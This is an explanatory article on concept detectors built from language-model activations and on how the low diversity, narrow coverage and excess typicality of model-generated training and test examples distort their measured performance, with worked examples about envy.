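# Limited diversity and coverage in model-generated examples for concept detection

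## Concept detectors and the model-written examples they are tested on

A concept detector is a program that decides whether a text expresses a named concept, such as deception, danger or envy. Many detectors take the numbers a language model computes while it processes the text and check them for a pattern that goes with the concept. Researchers first used these detectors to find out what information a model holds and at which stage of its processing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how researchers have since used them as safety monitors, which flag conversations that look dangerous or deceptive.

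Building a concept detector requires labelled examples, some that express the concept and some that don't, and testing it requires more. Another language model now usually writes both sets. Its examples are cheap and plentiful, but they tend to repeat a few topics and phrases and to express the concept in obvious ways. A detector can therefore score very well on them and much worse on text that people wrote.

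### Reading a concept off a model's activations

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers.

To get one vector per text, a detector's builder picks a layer and then reduces its token vectors to one. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built detectors for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and tried two ways of reducing the vectors. One keeps only the last token's vector, which can carry information about everything before it. The other averages the vectors of all the tokens.

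The simplest detector is a difference in means. Average the activations of the positive examples (those that express the concept), average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

w = (mean of positives) − (mean of negatives)

The result, w, is a reading vector, which is a direction in activation space. The score of a new text with activation h is the dot product h · w, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two envious texts have activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), with mean (3, 2), and two neutral texts have activations (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting the neutral mean from the envious mean gives w = (2, 1). A new text at (2, 2) scores 2×2 + 2×1 = 6, and one at (1, 1) scores 3, so the first looks more envious.

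The subtraction leaves in w anything that differs on average between the two groups. If the envious texts mostly take place in offices and the neutral ones in kitchens, w will point partly towards offices.

A linear probe also scores a text by a dot product with a single direction, but it learns that direction through training. Training turns each score into a probability, compares it with the true label, and adjusts the direction in small steps to reduce the error. Unlike a difference in means, the probe accounts for how much the examples vary within each group. It can give little weight to a number that differs between the groups on average but varies widely within them, and more weight to a small difference that is very consistent. This makes the probe better at detecting envy if the consistent difference is envy, but worse if it is some habit of whoever wrote the examples. In practice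 the two methods often perform about equally well. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between them at detecting concepts.

Both are usually compared with a prompting baseline, in which a language model is asked directly whether the concept is present. Wu and colleagues had a model rate the concept's presence from 0 to 2. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave the model a text with two possible continuations, one calling the situation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and converted their likelihoods into a probability.

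The main reason to use a probe instead of asking a model whether a concept is present is that a probe takes less compute. It can reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed, while asking requires a separate model run for each check. Abdelwahab and colleagues add that a prompted judge has access only to the text, which is a problem when a model's words are meant to mislead.

A small model's activations can also contain information that is missing from its answers. The interpretability company Goodfire built detectors of personal information for the Japanese firm Rakuten. In Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a detector on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 96%, compared with 51% for the same model when prompted. Larger prompted models did about as well as the detector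 but cost 10 to 500 times as much.

### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

A detector turns scores into decisions by flagging every text that scores above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of positive texts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative texts it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

Say six test texts get these scores:

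| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy present | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Envy absent | 6 | 3 | 1 |

With the threshold at 5, the detector flags the examples that scored 9, 7 and 6. Its true-positive rate is 2/3 and its false-positive rate is 1/3. At 3.5 it catches all three positives and still raises one false alarm. At 6.5 it raises no false alarms but misses the positive that scored 4.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (*Radiology*, 1982) showed that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a concept detector, it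 is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the detector gives the positive example the higher score, with ties counting as half. Suppose three positives score 9, 7 and 4, and three negatives score 6, 3 and 1. The 9 and the 7 are higher than all three negatives, and the 4 is higher than two of them, so the positive scores higher in eight of the nine pairs and the AUROC is 0.89. A detector that scores at random gets about 0.5, and one that ranks every positive above every negative gets 1.

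A probe can have a high AUROC and still have a poor detection rate at the threshold a monitor needs. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, but the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. They therefore propose using the probe as a first filter and having a model that uses more compute recheck the uncertain cases.

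### Why a language model writes the examples

The main reason to use model-written examples is that labelled conversations are scarce for exactly the concepts one most wants to monitor, as *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) points out. For example, nobody has a large archive of real chats in which an assistant schemes against its user, labelled line by line. Privacy is another reason. Rakuten wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in customers' messages, but training on those messages would have meant training on the information it was trying to protect. Goodfire therefore trained entirely on synthetic text, without access to the production data.

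And generation costs next to nothing. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example, at which rate 15,000 examples cost under a dollar.

The generator is the language model that writes the examples, and a generated set is the labelled collection it produces. For example, Abdelwahab and colleagues made a generated set for envy. They first defined envy roughly as resentment or discontent at an advantage that someone else seems to have and that one lacks and wants. Then they took sentences from old books as templates and had the generator write two new texts based on each, one with envy and one without.

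One template describes a man kissing a woman's hand in tears. In the envious version, someone scrolls through another person's flawless selfies and quietly shuts the laptop, holding back a sigh, while in the other, someone admires a profile picture and leaves a kind comment. The prompt specified a setting, such as the workplace, sport or social media, which changed every five examples. It also included an instruction to avoid words like "jealous". The finished set has 15,350 examples.

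The matched pairs make it harder to infer the label from sentence structure, and the varied settings help the examples cover different parts of life. But, as Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge, one model wrote all of the examples using one prompt.

### Low diversity, low coverage and excess typicality

People often complain that generated examples are "all the same", which combines three separate problems with diversity, coverage and typicality. Diversity is how much the examples in a set differ from one another. Coverage is how fully the set represents the range of real texts that express the concept. That range can be divided into kinds, which are recognisable types of text or situation in which the concept can occur, such as envy between siblings or envy of a colleague's promotion. Typicality is how obvious the examples are. A prototypical example shows the concept in its plainest form,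 and a borderline example makes competent people hesitate or disagree.

Here are a dozen invented texts, all meant as positive examples of envy, in four small sets:

| Set | Texts |
|---|---|
| Low diversity | "She forced a smile as her colleague took the promotion." / "She forced a smile as her sister unwrapped the ring." / "She forced a smile as her rival lifted the cup." |
| Low coverage | "Why is he on the Tokyo account? I've been here six years." / "Well done to Priya, who is always in the room when they hand out credit." / "Dan got the corner office, so I've started using the other stairs." |
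| Excess typicality | "My brother got the house and I hate him for it." / "Every photo of her holiday made me sick with wanting it." / "I train twice as hard and he gets the medal. It should be mine." |
| None of the three | "Lovely flat. It must help, having parents like yours." / "He asked what the neighbour's car had cost, then asked again at dinner." / "I can't bear it that her book sold and mine didn't." |

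The three texts about forced smiles cover work, family and sport, which is tolerable coverage for so few texts, but they are the same sentence with different nouns. The office texts differ in form and tone, and two are fairly subtle, but none shows envy outside work. The texts about the house, the holiday and the medal vary in wording and situation, but the envy is obvious in all of them. The last set has one plain case, one barbed compliment, and one man asking about a car who might only be curious.

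The distinction matters because fixing one fault may not fix the others. Telling the generator never to reuse an opening would fix the forced smiles but not the office texts. Adding family and sport to the list of topics would fix the office texts, but every new text could still be blatant.

The faults also differ in how easy they are to spot. A reader can detect low diversity by comparing the examples with each other. Low coverage is harder to detect because a thousand texts about envy in the office can be varied and still leave out envy between siblings. To notice that gap, the reader needs some idea of what real envy looks like, from experience or from real data. Judging typicality also requires this outside knowledge.

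Researchers sometimes make examples overly typical on purpose. McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, had a model rate the stakes of each example on a ten-point scale, then discarded those in the middle to be sure of the labels. That aim is sensible, but the filtering also removes the hard-to-label cases.

Negative examples can have the same faults. If every text without envy is cheerful, a detector of bad temper will appear to detect envy. A useful set needs hard negatives, which resemble the concept without expressing it, such as warm admiration of someone's success or anger at a rival who cheated.

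### The same fault in training data and in test data

If a detector is trained on the office texts, its reading vector will partly represent offices, and it will score a bitter remark about a sister's engagement too low. Excess typicality can cause a similar problem, since a detector trained on declarations of hatred may respond to strong feeling and miss a barbed compliment. Repetition mostly wastes examples, though a probe may also learn to respond to a repeated detail such as the forced smile. A good test will expose all of these problems.

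Put the same texts in a test set and the detector stays exactly as good or bad as it was. The measurement goes wrong instead. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.98 on office envy and 0.70 on every other kind, and office envy makes up a fifth of the real cases. If the same negatives serve for every kind, the overall AUROC is the average over the kinds, weighted by how common each is:

0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.756

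A test set of office texts alone would give 0.98. (The figures are invented; the averaging is exact.)

Excess typicality inflates AUROC more directly. Among the six scored texts, the positive that scored 4 could be the barbed compliment. A generator that writes only obvious envy would omit it, and the two remaining positives would outscore all three negatives, raising AUROC from 0.89 to 1. Omitting the negative that scored 6, perhaps a piece of warm admiration, would have the same effect.

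Low diversity in a test set makes the score less certain than it looks, though it doesn't necessarily raise it. If a detector catches 90% of 200 unrelated positive texts, the standard error of that figure is about 2 percentage points. If the 200 texts are instead ten sentences with twenty near-copies each, and the detector catches or misses each batch together, there are in effect only ten texts, and the standard error is about 9.5 points.

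Often the training and test examples have the same faults, because the builder generates one set and splits it at random. Abdelwahab and colleagues did this, using 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the test. A random split is good at catching a detector that has memorised its training texts, though near-copies on both sides of the split weaken this check. It cannot reveal a missing kind of text, because anything the generator never wrote is missing from both parts. The test part will also have the same common phrasings and the same share of obvious cases as the training part, so a detector that relies on them will still score well.

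Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that their test accuracy "may be slightly misleading". "Slightly" can only be a guess, because such a split cannot measure the gap.

Testing whether a detector works beyond its training data requires texts from another source. Goodfire tested its detectors for Rakuten on three sets of text, each less like the training data than the last: synthetic text from the same source, a mixture that included synthetic text closer to production in format and class balance, and real production messages. The real messages were more varied in format and length and had a different mix of personal information. This kind of difference between the texts used to build or test a detector and those it is used on is called a distribution shift. Some of Goodfire's detectors first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses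 them as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. These detectors were considerably more robust on the real messages than probes on the raw activations, a difference that the first test alone could not have revealed.

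## Why generated examples come out alike, and how to measure it

Generated examples resemble each other largely because of the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. This training makes the most likely answers to a request even more likely, until the model mostly gives a few of them and rarely gives others that are just as good. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. A model with mode collapse may be able to describe dozens of situations in which people feel envy, but still write about a colleague's promotion nearly every time.

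### How preference training narrows a model's output

Developers train a chat model in stages. First, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly written by people. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers then fine-tune it on sample answers to requests. Finally, in the classic method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chat model to produce answers with a high predicted rating, or reward. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

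Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the people who do the comparing. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. So when two answers are equally good, raters will tend to choose the more conventional one, and the reward picks up their taste:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, and r_true is the answer's true quality. π_ref(y | x) is the probability of that answer under the base model, which is used as a measure of its familiarity. The number α is how strongly the raters prefer familiar answers.

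*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is above zero using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher probability under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The paper estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each ± 0.07. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, so part of this effect may come from raters preferring clearer writing.

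Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the base model. The best solution to that problem has a known form, which is the base probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Substituting the formula for r turns the familiarity term into extra factors of the base probability:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When a request has many equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all of them and drops out. The tuned model then samples from the base model's distribution raised to a power above 1.

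Suppose the base model, on a request for a text about envy, picks a promotion with probability 0.5, a brother's house with probability 0.3 and a friend's talent with probability 0.2. At a power of 4 these become 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016. Dividing by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, gives about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The promotion was 2.5 times as likely as the talent and is now 39 times as likely, although no rater ever said that promotions make better examples. (The power of 4 is only an illustration. The measured α doesn't give a power directly, because the researchers fitted it to probabilities per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.)

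They also tracked diversity through the training of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage. On a scale where 0 means all answers have the same meaning, the base model scored 22.5% and the model after DPO scored 5.3%.

Preference training can't be the only cause, though. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports a 62% drop in one diversity measure between a base model and a version fine-tuned on sample reasoning and answers, a stage that involves no preference ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work with the opposite result, in which fine-tuning on sample answers preserved diversity and DPO destroyed it. Both may be right about the models concerned, since Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that the stage with the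 biggest loss varies between model families. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the chat format's markers of who is speaking also restrict the range of a model's answers.

### Asking for several answers at once

If a tuned model returns the most likely answer to any prompt, asking it for a list of examples should give more variety than asking for one at a time, because the most likely list of five jokes about coffee contains five different jokes. Zhang and colleagues also ask for the probabilities, with a prompt such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They call this verbalized sampling. They reason that asking for a distribution should lead the model to approximate the varied distribution it learned in pretraining.

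They tested it on poems, stories and jokes, drawing 30 samples per prompt with each method. The scores below are averages over several models, and a score of 100 means the answers have nothing in common in meaning.

| Task | One answer per call | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

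Verbalized sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but most of the gain came from asking for a list at all (about 60% for stories and nearly 90% for jokes). Human raters, who judged pairs of outputs on a four-point scale, also saw little difference between plain lists and verbalized sampling for jokes (2.93 against 3.01) and a larger one for poems (2.07 against 2.39).

An independent comparison was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how much of the set of possible answers to simple questions a model produced. GPT-4o's first hundred answers covered 92.8% of the set when the prompt asked for all the answers, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B, a small model, did slightly better with the probabilities. Dataset builders should therefore ask for lists, and treat the probabilities as an optional extra to test on the generator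 they are using.

Stated probabilities, unlike a plain list, let a builder request only answers below some probability threshold, say 0.1. Lowering the threshold generally makes the answers more varied, but on factual questions, thresholds under 0.01 often led models to return nothing. Quality also fell as the number of answers per call rose from 1 to 20.

The gain can matter a good deal for training data. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method, then fine-tuned a small model on each set. The model scored 27.2% on three mathematics tests before fine-tuning, 26.1% after training on questions requested one at a time, 30.5% after training on questions from plain lists, and 32.7% after training on questions from verbalized sampling.

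The method aims to recover how often things appear on the web. When the researchers asked models to name a US state, the probabilities they obtained came fairly close to how often each state appears in a large sample of web pages. Even a perfect match would have limited use, because the conversations a monitor has to check may have a very different mix of envy, or of deception, from the web.

### Repetition across calls and across models

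Separate calls to a generator share no memory. Each starts from the same prompt and the same probabilities, so it can't use earlier outputs to avoid repetition unless the builder adds them to the prompt.

With the three topics above, the chance that two independent calls choose the same one is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the base model that is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and for the tuned model it is about 0.76. Skobelev and colleagues call this the collision probability. Its inverse is an effective number of choices, the number of equally likely topics that would give the same collision probability. The base model has 2.6 effective topics and the tuned model has 1.3. The rarest topic, the friend's talent, is affected most. Twenty calls would miss it about 1% of the time with the base model and 64% of the time with the tuned model.

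Lists don't fully solve this. *Verbalized Sampling* asked Gemini 2.5 Pro 600 times to roll a fair die. The model rolled a four 297 times, a five 224 times and never rolled a one. When it was asked for five rolls in each of 120 calls, four of the numbers came up exactly 120 times each, a fifth came up 117 times and the sixth came up only three times. That is what one would see if almost every call returned the same five numbers. Similarly, a dataset builder who requests five envious texts per call can get the same five situations in every batch. In the die experiment, also asking for probabilities brought the rolls much closer to even.

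Researchers have also tried telling a model which answers it overuses. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs and asks it to match a target distribution. The paper concludes that instruction-tuned models can describe a distribution but can't sample from it.

Models from different companies often give the same answers, so using several generators may add less variety than expected. For example, Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all giving the same joke about coffee. The largest study of this, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), chose 100 open-ended requests from a collection that real users had sent to chatbots, and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. It compared each pair of answers using embeddings, which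 are vectors that another model computes to represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated.

When a single model answered the same request several times, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Different models sometimes used identical wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

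*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that those figures sound worse than they are. Jiang and colleagues compare them only with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a topic, language and rough length. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

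The criticism doesn't explain all of the convergence. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. Fifteen models from three companies wrote 750 metaphors for time. When a model labelled what each one compared time to, without using embeddings, 80.5% included a river. Nobody has measured how often people would choose a river, which is a very old metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowdsourced answers but dropped it because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

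A test set from a second generator provides some check on a concept detector trained on texts from the first, but the two sets may well overrepresent the same situations and have the same gaps.

### Variety that is missing and variety that goes unused

The details that models repeat can be hard to predict from the training text. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models from different developers to write a story, giving each model five wordings of the request a thousand times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words. About half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had someone called Elias.

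They then looked for the source. The name Elias appears about 900 times as often in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The name is just as rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3, one of the four models, whose training data is public. The 11 words are more common in the fine-tuning data, but only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contain any of them. The share rises at later stages, from 3.0% of stories in the sample answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but haven't tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are plentiful in the rest of the fine-tuning stories, and so towards bland stories about lighthouse keepers.

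The finding is hard to explain by typicality alone. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so sharpening alone can't make a rare name more likely than common ones. Either the base model's distribution for "a story an assistant would write" already differs a lot from ordinary fiction, or some other part of the reward favours such stories. So a builder can't assume that a generator will overproduce whatever is common in real text, and can only find out what it does overproduce by reading a few hundred of its outputs.

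Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated about 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, combining 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects. They had models write about 70,000 prompts so that no single wording could explain any repetition. The poems were still very repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and 16.8% of the poems by the Ministral models opened with "in twilight's hush".

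Yet the same models had large vocabularies. Even the one with the fewest rhymes rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs, though it seldom used most of them. In each model's poems, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all uses, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are more lazy than incapable. They acknowledge that the human comparison is rough, because that collection has only 1,442 poems by published poets. The difference in size may also explain some of the gap, since a larger collection has more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs.

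Whether a generator's unused variety helps depends on how many texts one generates. If a generator writes about envy between siblings once in 10,000 texts, a set of 5,000 has a 39% chance of containing at least one such text. A researcher can find rare cases like this in a million poems, but a typical dataset for a detector will contain few or none. Since the generator can write them, a prompt that names the situation should produce them.

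Not all models collapse on all tasks. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small chat models with people by dividing each model's collision probability by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. On survey questions, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they had started above or below it.

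### What temperature can and cannot change

Temperature is the usual setting for making a model's output more random. At temperature T, sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. For the three topics, a temperature of 4 would undo the power of 4 and restore the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

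Real systems can't apply temperature that way, because they generate one token at a time. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of a promotion and a brother's house more even, but it does the same for a correct word and a wrong one. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that in conversations between several models, text was less coherent at a temperature of 2, and diversity of meaning had no simple relation to temperature. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) shows that high temperatures harm mathematical reasoning by causing wrong choices at a few sensitive positions. A labelled example also has sensitive positions, such as the clause that makes a remark envious, so a high temperature may well produce more texts that don't match their labels.

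Raising the temperature within a moderate range increases diversity somewhat. *Verbalized Sampling* found that between 0.4 and 1.4, higher temperatures generally gave more varied but lower-quality poems, and that combining temperature with verbalized sampling worked better than either alone. But temperature has a small effect compared with training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampling a base model at 0.6 instead of 1.0, with a slightly different cut-off for unlikely tokens, reduced diversity by 11%, while fine-tuning reduced it by 62%.

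Temperature also can't change the order of the options, even in the ideal case where it applies to whole answers. Skobelev and colleagues give an example with six outcomes, which could be six kinds of envy:

| Kind | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Real text | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The real texts have 4 effective kinds and the generator has 3. At some temperature the generator will also reach 4, which matches the diversity of the real texts exactly. But kind 6 will still be the one it generates least often, even though it is one of the two most common kinds in the real texts.

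### Counting copies and repeated phrases

The simplest measurement is the near-duplicate rate, the share of texts that have a close copy elsewhere in the set. It requires a similarity measure and a threshold. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "She forced a smile as her colleague took the promotion" and "She forced a smile as her sister unwrapped the ring" share 7 of 13 distinct words, a score of 0.54. Without function words, they share 2 of 8, a score of 0.25. A threshold of 0.8 would miss this pair with or without function words, so it is best to read some pairs at various scores before choosing a threshold.

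Matthews and Hamilton also counted how often each three-word opening appeared across the poems. This check takes minutes and would have revealed the forced smiles.

A second family of measures counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, use one called distinct-n:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

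A score of 1 means that no n-gram occurs twice. Take the three forced-smile texts from the previous section and the three about envy in the office, and count two-word runs within each text:

| Set | Two-word runs | Different ones | Distinct-2 | Areas of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced smiles | 27 | 17 | 0.63 | Work, family, sport |
| Office envy | 36 | 36 | 1.00 | Work |

The office texts get a perfect distinct-n score but cover one area of life, while the forced-smile examples score badly but cover three. Distinct-n measures repeated wording well, but a builder who used it to choose between these sets would pick the one with worse coverage.

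Compression ratio measures much the same thing without a choice of n. It is the size of a file containing all the texts divided by the file's size after compression with a program such as gzip. The program replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so a higher ratio means more repetition. But gzip only searches back about 32 kilobytes, so it misses copies that are further apart in the file.

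All these measures depend on the size of the set. As a set grows, each text is more likely to have a near-copy and a smaller share of phrases are new, so the near-duplicate rate rises and distinct-n falls even if the generator hasn't changed. A fair comparison of two sets needs samples of equal size, with texts of similar length.

### Embedding distance and the Vendi score

Mean embedding distance is meant to detect when texts express the same idea in different words, which word counts can't do. It is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. The scores above for poems, stories and jokes are mean embedding distances, expressed as percentages.

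This measure is an average, so it can hide a cluster of copies among otherwise varied texts. It also relies on embeddings, which respond to style as well as ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, which raised the effective rank of each model's answers (roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings vary) from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of distinct ideas, as labelled by a language model, went from 3.34 to 3.99, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

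The Vendi score combines all the similarities into an effective number of different texts. For n texts, put the similarity of every pair in an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. Then find the table's eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. These are n non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and they show how the variation is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

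Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0 and add nothing to the sum, and the score is 1. If no two texts have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

Suppose a set consists of the three forced smiles and the man who keeps asking what the neighbour's car cost. Let the forced smiles have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0 with the fourth text:

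| K | Smile 1 | Smile 2 | Smile 3 | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Smile 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Smile 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of K are 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 for what the smile texts have in common, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 twice for the differences between them, and 1 for the car text. Dividing by 4 gives 0.7, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.250 + 0.092 + 0.092 + 0.347 = 0.781, and exp(0.781) is 2.18. The set therefore counts as about two different texts, as we would expect from three similar texts and one unrelated one.

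Four texts with four different ideas, all written in answer to the same prompt, would have similarities of about 0.7 by Schaeffer and colleagues' measurements. The eigenvalues after division are 0.775 and three times 0.075, which again gives a Vendi score of 2.18, the same as for three near-copies and one unrelated text. Raw similarities between answers to one prompt are high even when the ideas differ, so the score means little by itself. It is useful for comparisons, for example between two prompts for the same concept, with the same embedding model and equal numbers of texts. The best comparison is with texts that people wrote.

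### From diversity to coverage

A human reference set can be used in two ways. The first is to compute the same diversity score on the human and generated sets. For example, suppose 500 human texts have a Vendi score of 40 and 500 generated ones have a score of 15. The generated set then has too little variety. But two sets with equal scores can still vary in different ways. Suppose the generated texts are evenly split between envy at work, in sport and on social media, and the human ones between envy at work, between siblings and between friends. If texts of the same kind have similarity 1 and others have similarity 0, both sets have a Vendi score of exactly 3, although envy at work is the only kind they share.

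The second way measures coverage directly. It uses the same distances but takes them from each human text to the generated ones:

coverage = share of human texts with at least one generated text within distance d

In the example with three kinds each, a third of the human texts have a generated neighbour, so coverage is 1/3. If the generated texts were all office texts, every human text about siblings would lack a neighbour, even if their vocabulary was rich. The builder can read the uncovered human texts to see which kinds are missing.

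The result depends on the distance d. If d is too large, a text about a sister's engagement will count as covered by one about a colleague's promotion, because both mention good news and a forced smile. One can set d by having people sort human texts into kinds, then finding the distance that best separates pairs of the same kind from pairs of different kinds. No distance will separate them perfectly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers express the same idea. With a few hundred human texts, it may be simpler to label the kinds in the human and generated texts and compare the two lists.

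Coverage also needs a benchmark, because even real texts don't fully cover other real texts. If one half of the human set covers 80% of the other half, we can expect a generated set the size of one half to cover about 80% at best.

Reversing the roles gives the share of generated texts that have a human text nearby. A low share can mean that the generator has produced texts unlike anything people write, which raise every diversity score. Zhu and colleagues found that their generated stories became less realistic as they became more diverse. They generated seven sets of short stories, using more seed topics in each successive set to increase diversity, and measured how far the distribution of each set was from that of real stories. The distance was 2.45 for the least diverse set and 3.02 for the most diverse. Models trained on the more diverse sets still did better on real stories, though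 never as well as models trained on real stories.

The human texts need checking for gaps and authorship. If they all came from a single office forum, a set containing only office texts would look complete by comparison. After the failed pilot of Schaeffer and colleagues, anyone who pays strangers online for human examples should first check that people wrote them.

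## Listing the kinds of text a concept covers and budgeting examples for each

A generator may write about envy between siblings only when asked, so the builder has to list that situation, and every other one that matters, before generation starts. The builder defines the concept, lists the kinds of text in which it occurs, and tags each generated example with its kind. The builder can also use the tags to measure how well a probe trained on one kind of text detects the concept in the others. In the most detailed study so far, how well detection carries over between kinds explains most of the difference in how many examples different concepts need.

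### Defining the concept

The list of kinds depends on how the concept is defined. Suppose someone comments "So jealous of your holiday!" under a friend's photo. If envy requires resentment, the comment is a hard negative. If it doesn't, the comment is a positive, and the list needs to include friendly envy.

*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, borrows a social science framework that makes this decision explicit. The framework distinguishes a background concept, which is everything people associate with a word, from a systematized concept, which is one explicit definition of it. Labels and tests come after the definition, so people can argue separately about whether the definition captures what they care about and whether the test measures what it describes. Without a written definition, these disagreements are hard to tell apart.

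*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng et al., 2026) proposes writing each such definition as a set of patterns, which are sentences with slots. A pattern for envy might be "a person resents [rival]'s [advantage] and shows it by [expression]". The rival could be a colleague, a sibling, a friend or a stranger online, and each value has its own definition, with examples or rules about what to include and exclude. Every sensible combination of values is then a candidate kind of text.

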